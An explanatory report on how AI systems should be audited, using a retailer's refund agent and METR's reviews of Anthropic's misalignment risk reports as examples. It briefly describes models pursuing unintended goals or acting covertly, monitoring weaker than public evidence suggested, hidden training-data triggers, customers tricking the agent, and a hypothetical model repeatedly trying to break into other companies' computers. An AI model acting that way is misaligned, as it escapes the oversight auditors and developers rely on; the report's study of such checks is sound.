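Under the EU's AI Act, whether a changed high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment also depends partly on what the first one covered. As Schnurr explains, a change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes over the provider's legal duties.

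The European Commission's general guide to product rules, on which the Act's concept draws, says that companies doing a new assessment don't have to repeat tests of aspects that the change leaves unaffected. But it is hard to know which aspects those are. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system improves its accuracy under a plan it declared in advance, so the change probably isn't substantial. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the second system may raise fewer justified alarms even though nobody has changed it.

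The EU's trigger also gives providers a reason to describe expected changes as broadly as they can in the first assessment, because changes they foresaw are less likely to require another. An FDA plan is harder to broaden in this way because each change needs its own test. A standard that borrowed the EU's trigger should also require a test for each change.

Companies still have little guidance on which changes count as a substantial modification. When a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system, Schnurr says only that the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which it was still preparing in June 2026. There is some time left, because according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the high-risk rules now apply from December 2027 for systems classified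 by their use and from August 2028 for those in regulated products. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so its auditor could use the Act's test for substantial modification but would not have to.

### Conclusions that lapse

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an audit conclusion remain valid only while stated facts stay true. These validity conditions might include the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If a condition no longer holds, the certificate loses its status or drops to a lower level until an auditor has reviewed the change. The auditor would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave the fastest-changing parts to automated monitoring.

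This is the best available answer for a system like the refund agent because it doesn't require anyone to predict every change. But Brundage and his co-authors concede that there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to require a new audit. The conditions also protect the insurer only if someone notices when they are no longer met.

A large increase in the error rate shows up much sooner than a small one. If the refund agent is exactly at the insurer's limit, about 1 in 150 of its refunds is unauthorised. A reviewer who checks 100 random refunds a day, which takes a little over three hours, will find about two unauthorised refunds every three days. If a change to the agent makes the rate ten times higher, the reviewer will probably find six or seven on the first day. If the rate doubles, the reviewer will need about two weeks to distinguish the increase from chance.

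In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports a disagreement about this kind of monitoring. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behavior without the model detecting it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, is less convinced, because samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Chiodo's approach suits the refund agent, because the insurer can afford two weeks of extra refunds, but it doesn't suit a model whose first failure could be catastrophic.

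### Checking which model is in service

The factory can compare the hash of its crack detector's weights with that of the audited version every morning. The retailer can't do this, because the model runs on the supplier's computers. A dishonest reseller could charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. Lu and colleagues cite a study that observed commercial services swapping models without telling customers.

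*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors often see only what an ordinary user sees. They can still send the service a set of questions and compare its answers with those of the model the provider claims to run. Lu and colleagues tested six such methods, and all of them flagged honest providers as cheating under some legitimate settings. Three did so every time the provider switched reasoning off. A larger sample doesn't help, because it makes harmless differences in settings easier to detect.

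They propose listing the permitted configurations as part of the claim. The auditor records how the model behaves in each one and rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. When they compared their evidence on Qwen3.5-27B with the default settings alone, they wrongly accused 68.6% of honest services. Comparing it with all nine permitted configurations reduced the false accusation rate to 1.4%. The method also detected substitutes very reliably across eight models.

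The refund agent's auditor could use the same idea, but Lu and colleagues tested only coding agents. For commercial models, they took their reference answers from the developer's own service, so the comparison can expose a cheating reseller but not a change the developer has made to the model since the audit. To detect such a change, the auditor would need reference answers saved at the time of the audit.

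Secure hardware provides stronger evidence. A protected area of the chip can sign a statement of which code and weights it has loaded, and the auditor compares this with the audited version. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) recommends this as the most robust protection against hidden substitution, because statistical tests are much weaker when a provider swaps the model for only some randomly chosen requests. But the provider has to install the hardware and let auditors verify the software. A standard could require secure hardware for new contracts and accept statistical tests until the hardware is widely available.

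### Five validity conditions for the refund agent

The report on the refund agent could state that its conclusion holds only while these five conditions are true.

| Condition | How someone checks it |
|---|---|
| 1. The supplier serves the model version named in the report | The supplier promises to announce changes, and the auditor's software compares the model with saved reference answers every week |
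| 2. The instructions, filters and settings match the auditor's copy | Software compares the hashes every day |
| 3. The agent has only the two listed tools, and the payment tool rejects refunds above $500 | Software compares the tools' code every day and attempts a refund of $501 |
| 4. The refund policy is the same, and attempts to trick the agent stay below 2% of cases | The retailer reports new policies and classifies a random sample of cases every week |
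| 5. Daily checks of 100 random refunds find at most 12 unauthorised ones in a month | An employee does the checks, and the auditor repeats some of them |

The fifth condition is meant to catch changes that the other four miss. An agent at the insurer's limit would make about 20 unauthorised refunds in a month's sample of 3,000, and would exceed the threshold of 12 about 96% of the time. An agent with a fifth of that error rate would make about four and almost never cause a false alarm.

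Suppose the retailer first wants to change the instruction "Ask for a photo before refunding a broken item" to "Be kind to customers whose items arrive broken, and ask for a photo before refunding". This would break the second condition, but the report can include a plan for such changes, as an FDA authorisation does. Under that plan, the change needs a partial retest. The instruction is in the model's input for every case, including those that don't involve broken items, so the auditor reruns all 10,000 cases from the original test with the new wording, using saved replies from the order tool. At 5 cents per case, this costs $500.

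A person then reads only the refunds that the agent pays now but didn't pay the first time. If the agent decides 2% of the cases differently and half of those are new payments, there are 100 to read, which takes a little over three hours instead of 50. The new wording passes if the agent makes no more than four mistakes, counting both new ones and old ones it repeats. The auditor also reruns the 300 scripted tricks, none of which may succeed. The auditor should regularly replace some of the cases so that the retailer doesn't keep rewording until the same ones pass.

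Next, the retailer wants to add the tool that sends refunds to a new bank card when a customer's old one has expired. Adding it would break the third condition, so the tool should stay off until the agent passes a larger partial retest. The auditor reruns the 10,000 cases because the tool's description might affect other decisions, but none of those cases shows how the agent uses the tool.

The size of the additional test depends on how much of the insurer's limit is left. If the original test found one unauthorised refund in 10,000 cases, and the rerun finds no more, the auditor can be 97.5% confident that the agent pays fewer than about 110 unauthorised refunds a month. That leaves about 90 of the 200 that the insurer allows. If 1,000 honest customers a month use the new tool, the agent can get up to 9% of their cases wrong without exceeding the limit. About 40 test cases without a mistake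 are enough for 97.5% confidence that the error rate is no higher than that. The auditor can then be at least 95% confident that both estimates hold.

Forty cases are enough only for honest customers. Thieves would seek out a tool that sends money to a new card, and the auditor can't tell from last month's records how many would try. The auditor therefore also needs 300 new scripted attempts to misuse the tool, none of which results in a payout, and must repeat the 200 hours of attacks by skilled testers.

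Finally, the supplier replaces the model. This breaks the first condition, and the conclusion is no longer valid, because every decision the agent makes depends on the model. The auditor has to repeat the whole original test. If the supplier announces the change and keeps the old version available, the retailer can first rerun old cases on the new model and then send it a tenth of its customers. Those customers produce about 670 cases a day, so the retailer collects the 10,000 live cases for the new test in 15 days. During that time, the old conclusion still covers the other customers.

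If the supplier changes the model without notice, the retailer has no such choice. The audit conclusion should then lapse from the last weekly check the model passed, not from the day someone discovered the change, because nobody knows which model handled the cases in between.

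## Setting the level of assurance, the auditor's access and the auditor's qualifications

The report on the refund agent now has criteria, a sampling plan and five conditions that keep it valid. The insurer still needs to know how thoroughly the auditor worked, what the retailer let the auditor see, and whether the auditor had a reason to be lenient.

### Whether accounting's two levels carry over

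Limited and reasonable assurance can both be applied to the refund agent with little difficulty, because unauthorised refunds can be counted and the limit of 1 in 1,000 cases is the same at both levels. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 closed cases at random. The retailer's own staff check the 1,500 refunds among them, find two that the policy doesn't allow, and state that the agent meets the limit.

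For reasonable assurance, the auditor might recheck all 1,500 refunds, which takes 50 hours. For limited assurance, the auditor might ask the staff how they worked and recheck 150 of the refunds they approved, which takes five hours. Even if all 150 are correct, the staff could have missed errors in up to 2% of the refunds they approved, or about 30, while the insurer's limit allows only 10 in 10,000 cases. The auditor is therefore relying mostly on the retailer's staff, and the negative wording of a limited conclusion reflects this.

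The two levels, limited and reasonable assurance, fit a developer of general-purpose models less well because they describe only how much risk of error the auditor accepts about a given subject matter. Audits of a large AI developer also differ in how much of the company the auditor examines and how far the auditor trusts what the company provides. One auditor might test a single chatbot for three weeks, while another spends two years inside the company with access to everything.

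### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives the paper's description of each level and its January 2026 estimate of when auditors could work at that level. With black-box access, the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the system's internals, and white-box access gives a full view.

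| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Problems the auditor can find | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Private tests for dangerous abilities; brief attack testing; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Achievable now |
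| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety and decision records; interviews across departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive attack testing; checking that the audited model is the one in service | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring of models and computing; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
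| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several independent teams; checks on the hardware itself; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They have AAL-4 in mind for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

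AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", but it only partly matches the accounting level of that name. The conclusions are worded similarly, and the paper's example for AAL-1 is that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". But at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, while a financial auditor who gives reasonable assurance has to look for material misstatements from fraud as well as from mistakes. In this respect, AAL-2 provides less than reasonable assurance, and AAL-3 is closer to it. The paper also notes that AAL-1 engagements would not count as audits under some other fields' standards. A drafter who borrows both scales should therefore define them separately.

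### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report

A real engagement makes it easier to judge whether these levels work. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report with a section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security professionals.

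The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. Three of them are that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder kinds of hidden misalignment.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

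The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

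Why METR agreed affects how long the conclusion can last. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities may no longer hold for the next model, and METR's measurements show that capabilities grow quickly. An auditor who reaches such a conclusion should make the models' capabilities a validity condition.

A best guess also differs from an assurance conclusion. An accountant who found the evidence far from adequate would have to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one, whatever the accountant personally believed. METR had faced this situation in the spring, when it reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low (METR, 2026). It found that a survey had too few participants and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone,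 but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Both kinds of statement are useful to a reader, but a standard should require auditors to keep them apart. In the report, the auditor could first state whether the company's evidence supports its claim, and then, under a separate heading, what they believe and why.

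The October review doesn't fit any of the four levels. METR read a detailed internal safety argument, which is typical of AAL-2, but it ran fewer tests than AAL-1 requires.

### Whether AAL-2 audits have taken place

Other METR projects come closer to AAL-2. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies might operate beyond their developers' control. The assessment covered one month, while AAL-2 requires several.

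The nearest candidate is METR's work on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published in November 2026. For this assessment, Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and a lot of other non-public data. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The additional access had led to a more specific disagreement than in October.

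Even this work falls short of a full AAL-2 audit. It examined the pace of research, whereas AAL-2 calls for a broad review of a company's safety practices. AAL-2 also requires accredited auditors, and in January Brundage and his co-authors were still recommending that someone set up an accreditation programme. Auditors therefore gained the access the paper expected by mid-2026, or close to it, before the institutions were ready.

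Three weeks before the November assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, and that Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it finds them justified.

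Deeper access can make a report harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted nothing from the lightweight October review. For the November assessment, it could redact any non-public information, and it redacted much of the evidence. It said the aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them.

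A standard should make that disclosure compulsory. It could also require the company to show the auditor both the full and the public version of any report, as Anthropic did for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The auditor could then tell readers whether the public version is misleading.

### Cost, leaks and false precision

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. It argues that automation could lower the price, and that only high risks justify the higher levels. This is a good answer to concerns about cost for a company that spends billions on computing, but not for the retailer, since even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost as much as the insurer is willing to lose in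 three months. The levels were not meant for such products, and a standard that covers both kinds of audit will need a cheaper scale for the retailer.

Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. An auditor with access to several companies is an attractive target for thieves, and attackers have already targeted METR. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that in March someone stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information but considered both incidents near-misses.

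Besides work on the developer's premises, Brundage and his co-authors suggest a secure computing environment that lets auditors run tests without copying anything out. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only with small systems that weren't in use. Company laptops give similar protection because the secrets stay on the company's equipment, but they may let the company see what the auditor is looking at. Brundage and his co-authors want the company to be unable to observe the tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. A standard should therefore let auditors read secrets on the developer's machines but keep their own tests elsewhere.

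The hardest objection to answer is that four numbered levels sound more exact than they are. Each level combines duration, access, methods and trust in the company, and real audits don't vary in all of these together. METR's October review would have looked stronger than it was if labelled by METR's access to documents, and weaker if labelled by METR's testing. In response, the paper says that each level comes with a list of what it can't detect, and calls the framework "an early step". The lists are probably the most valuable part. A standard could use them without the numbers by requiring every report to state what the auditor saw, what it tested independently, and whether it assumed that the company was honest.

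### What the auditors need to know

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all this expertise, so the paper allows a lead auditor to hire subcontractors, provided that the lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit. The same rule applies to accountants who use outside experts.

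Auditing the refund agent requires a smaller team, but an accountant alone would struggle. An accountant who knows little about statistics might count ten runs of the same 300 scenarios as 3,000 independent trials. An AI engineer would probably avoid that mistake but might accept test cases chosen by the retailer. The team also needs a skilled tester who can think like a fraudster, and someone who can apply the refund policy to unusual cases.

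ISO/IEC 42006 sets competence requirements for auditors of AI management systems, but none for people who test a model's behaviour. Degrees and years of experience are poor evidence of competence in such a young field. A standard could instead require candidates to find a set share of the faults planted in a practice system.

A lead auditor might also put a respected name on work that a subcontractor did. The paper suggests that lead auditors personally sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

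### Depending on the client for money, access and evidence

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it had set up. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor in this position risks losing both kinds of income if it refuses to approve the accounts, and it may have to criticise its own advice.

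The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It also introduced a cooling-off period, so an audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for the firm within the past year.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar rules for AI, with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI developers. Strict rules could leave too few auditors, because many experts have recently worked for AI developers or own shares in them. The paper would let a former employee work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, but neither a former employee nor anyone who directly owns shares in the developer could lead the audit. These exceptions are reasonable as long as the audit report discloses them. The ban on consulting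 needs no exception, because someone who wrote the refund agent's instructions shouldn't audit it and the retailer can easily find another auditor.

Financial auditors often have to limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An auditor that works only for the five largest AI developers would exceed this limit, because at least one of them must provide 20% or more of its income. The limit also would not have restricted Andersen's work for Enron, which provided less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue but was a very large client for the Houston office that audited it. An AI standard could apply the limit to the office or team that does the work, and allow a higher percentage for specialised AI auditors until there are more clients.

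It would be better if the company under audit didn't pay at all, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result still hopes to be hired again next year. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* requires payment from another source only at AAL-3, although it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. For the refund agent, the insurer can hire the auditor and add the cost to the premium. The insurer loses money if the auditor is too lenient, so it has more reason than the retailer to want an honest audit.

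An auditor can also depend on a client for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to check Anthropic, and says that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR, and adds that it has too few staff.

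Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking regulators placing inspectors inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its inspectors. METR could deal with the social ties by assigning other staff, but it can't make Anthropic give it access. Anthropic also says in its announcement that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company operationally, which is hard to reconcile with their using its laptops and offices. A standard could reduce the problem by requiring a fixed-term contract and requiring the auditor to announce publicly if the company ends it early.

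The audit firm EY depended on its client for evidence when it audited Wirecard, a German payments company. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines probably did not exist. EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for years. For part of that time, it had accepted documents about such balances from Wirecard and a trustee without confirming them directly with the bank.

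An AI auditor who reads only the developer's documents takes a similar risk, even if everyone is honest. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed it. An auditor who relied on the company's statements during that time would have repeated the mistake.

AI audits differ from the audits in these scandals in two ways. EY could have asked the bank, which had its own record of the money, but nobody outside an AI developer has a record of its internal tests, so the auditor has to repeat some of them. Investigators could also compare Enron's accounts with detailed accounting rules. AI has no such criteria yet, so an auditor who is too lenient with a developer may not break any rule.

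### Boeing and delegated certification

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down automatically, based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn the full extent of the change until after the first crash, in October 2018. That crash and a second in March 2019 killed 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that some of the authorised employees had known about safety problems but had not told the FAA.

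The Boeing case is evidence against letting a developer's own staff certify its models, even if they formally answer to an outside authority. It is weaker evidence against the arrangement between METR and Anthropic, because Boeing employed its approvers, whereas METR's researchers work for another organisation and can publish their findings.

The FAA had the power to keep the aircraft on the ground, so it had a decision to delegate, whereas METR has no such power over a model. Delegation had also been common in aviation for decades, during which flying became much safer. Part of the failure was that a change to the software did not trigger a new review of the whole system, which is a reason to have validity conditions whoever does the checking. A standard could still let a developer's staff run the routine tests if the auditor chooses the tests, repeats some of them, and hears directly from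 staff who have concerns.

### Legal protection and liability

Auditors who test an AI system have to do things that its owner normally forbids, such as trying to obtain fraudulent refunds from a retailer's AI agent. The retailer can permit this, but the tests also send thousands of hostile messages to the model the agent runs on. If another company supplies that model, it might block the account or threaten to sue. The auditor therefore needs written permission from both companies.

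*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours, which are laws or promises that protect people who test in good faith. The protection would apply only to auditors who follow established best practices, and it should not result in nobody being liable for harm. A standard can't change the law, but it can define those practices so that a law or contract can refer to them.

Auditors should also be liable to the people they mislead, within limits. When Wirecard collapsed, German law capped an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence at €4 million for a listed company, while investors had lost billions. Germany raised the cap to €16 million in 2021. A low cap gives auditors less reason to be careful. But unlimited liability would drive away small non-profits such as METR, which have much of the expertise and couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe. A sensible compromise would be to make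 auditors fully liable for hiding findings or claiming work they did not do, cap their liability for honest mistakes, and require them to carry insurance up to the cap.

### Professional standards and the public's interest

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap aimed to make AI assurance a recognised profession. It counted more than 524 companies in the British market and projected that the market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, would grow to £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI were reduced. Independent third-party firms were only a small part of this market. The government planned to convene a group of experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that AI assurers need. The group would also work on what information companies should give to assurers. An £11 million fund would pay for new assurance methods.

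These were sensible first steps, since nobody can certify professionals before agreeing on what they should know. However, the government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, and the official website now marks the roadmap as a historic document. Drafters can use its ideas, but a standard that depended on the code or the skills framework would first need a commitment from the new government.

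Qualified and independent auditors can still assess the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit that works on civil rights in technology, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of assessment could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on audits of hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change how employers behave.

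The refund agent's report is open to the same criticism, since it leaves out the customers the agent wrongly refused. If a regulator required such audits to protect the public, the standard would have to give customers a say in the criteria.

### A limited assurance conclusion for the refund agent

The insurer might accept limited assurance for a one-month trial policy with a low maximum payout, but it should probably ask for reasonable assurance for full cover. The other 45 hours of checking cost $6,750 at $150 an hour, which is little compared with possible losses of $100,000 a month. The main part of a limited assurance report could read as follows.

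> We carried out a limited assurance engagement under ISAE 3000 (Revised) on the retailer's statement that its refund agent paid unauthorised refunds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the customer cases closed in November 2026. The appendix defines "case" and "unauthorised refund" and lists the agent's configuration. We drew 10,000 of these cases at random. The retailer's staff checked the 1,500 refunds among them and found two that were unauthorised. We asked the staff how they had worked and rechecked 150 of the refunds they had approved. This is much less work than reasonable assurance requires, and our own checks could not show that the error rate was below the limit. Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the retailer's statement is materially misstated. We give no conclusion on requests that the agent wrongly refused; tricks that customers did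 not try in November, or a large increase in attempts; the agent's fairness, its handling of personal data, or whether the refund policy is lawful; the model's training data, including any hidden trigger planted in it; or the call-centre version of the agent and any other product that uses the same model. Our conclusion covers November 2026, and the insurer may rely on it for later months only while the five validity conditions in the appendix hold. We wrote this report for the retailer and the insurer. The retailer may not use it to advertise the agent as reliable or safe.

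## Deciding who writes the standard and in what order

The retailer and the insurer could agree on the refund agent's criteria themselves because they wanted the report for a contract between them. Nobody can negotiate in the same way for everyone a frontier model might harm, so an institution with wider authority has to write the rules for auditing AI developers. It may not have long, because six companies have promised such audits and Illinois will require them from 2028.

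### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). These layers closely resemble a listed company's controls over its accounts.

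| Layer | For a frontier model | For a listed furniture maker's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Staff monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | A second employee approves every large payment |
| Internal checking team | The team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Internal auditors check that the approvals really happen |
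| Outside auditor | An auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work | An audit firm examines the accounts and, at larger American companies, the controls over them |
| Independent board committee | The committee oversees the other three layers and receives their reports | An audit committee appoints the audit firm and hears its findings |

The resemblance ends with the company and the people it hires. The furniture maker's audit firm works under rules that neither company can change. One body writes the accounting standards, another writes the auditing standards and inspects the firm's work, and investors can sue. The accord adds nothing comparable and creates no legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards, and the text leaves room for later laws.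 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may do the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by giving a team of specialists six months and full access to its logs, or by hiring the consultants who designed its monitoring and giving them three weeks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

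The accord also defines what the outside auditor assesses, though its readers may not notice. The auditor assesses whether the controls work, as in a SOC 2 examination, not whether the model is safe. A developer could earn a clean report for monitoring that detects every attempt by its model to break into another company's computers, even if the model makes such attempts every week.

### What Illinois will require

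In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers, under a law usually called SB 315. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, and developers must hire an auditor every year starting in January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* put the cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so a first fine might be no larger than the cost of a thorough audit.

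The law otherwise closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template shared by all three. Each state requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but California and New York do not require an audit. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and generally allows 15 days for a report, while New York's takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours.

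Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor in Illinois will examine whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls ensure that it does. One of the developer's main duties under the law is to implement its own safety framework. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to withhold any model that helps beginners make a pathogen in more than 5% of attempts, and another promises to "consider further safeguards" if tests raise concerns. If both release models that scored 6%, the first developer fails its audit, but the second could pass if it held a meeting about safeguards before the release.

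The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have technical expertise in AI safety. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" means the AICPA's rules for auditing accounts, which don't cover how to test a model. The law therefore relies on a standard that either concerns a different subject or doesn't exist yet. The law is more specific about independence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor therefore can't own shares in the developer, but presumably it can still have an incentive to get its contract renewed. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

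Congress could still overturn all this. The White House has proposed legislation that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to a machine-written summary in the policy database AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The proposal had not become law when AGORA collected the document in July.

### Comparing the possible authors

Seven kinds of institution could write the missing standard, or parts of it.

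| Candidate | Authority | Technical knowledge | Speed | Independence from developers | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC's AI committee (JTC 1/SC 42) | Recognised worldwide | Strong on management, weaker on frontier models | About three years per standard | Mixed | None |
| European committee (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21) | Legal effect in the EU if the Commission accepts the standard | Similar | 38 months to the first AI Act standard | Mixed | Through EU regulators |
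| IAASB and AICPA | Recognised in many countries | Strong on assurance, weak on AI | About two years to publish, longer to take effect | High, though audit firms have their own interests | Through professional discipline |
| US standards centre, formerly CAISI | A government body, but no regulator | Strong | Fast for guidance | Works with developers by agreement | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | A government body, but no regulator | Strong | Fast for guidance | Needs developers' goodwill for access | None |
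| Industry groups | Only over their members | Strongest | Fastest | None | Expulsion at most |
| New supervisor like the PCAOB | Set by law | It would have to hire experts | Years to set up | High if a levy pays for it | Strong |

The ISO/IEC committee on AI wrote ISO/IEC 42001, and certifiers in many countries already know how to work with its documents. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and a standard needs the support of two-thirds of those that participate actively. Countries that disagree about how much risk to accept can still agree that a company should document its risks. This is probably one reason the committee has produced requirements for procedures but no thresholds that models must meet. It would be well suited to writing shared definitions, but is unlikely to set thresholds.

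The European committee has more legal weight. A company that follows one of its harmonised standards gets a presumption of conformity, so regulators treat it as complying with the matching parts of the AI Act unless they can show otherwise. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and the committee missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others are still under development.

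EN 18286 covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk AI systems, so like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns the organisation and not the behaviour of its systems. By October, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code gives them no presumption of conformity. If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the committee again needed 38 months, the first standard for general-purpose models would appear in March 2030.

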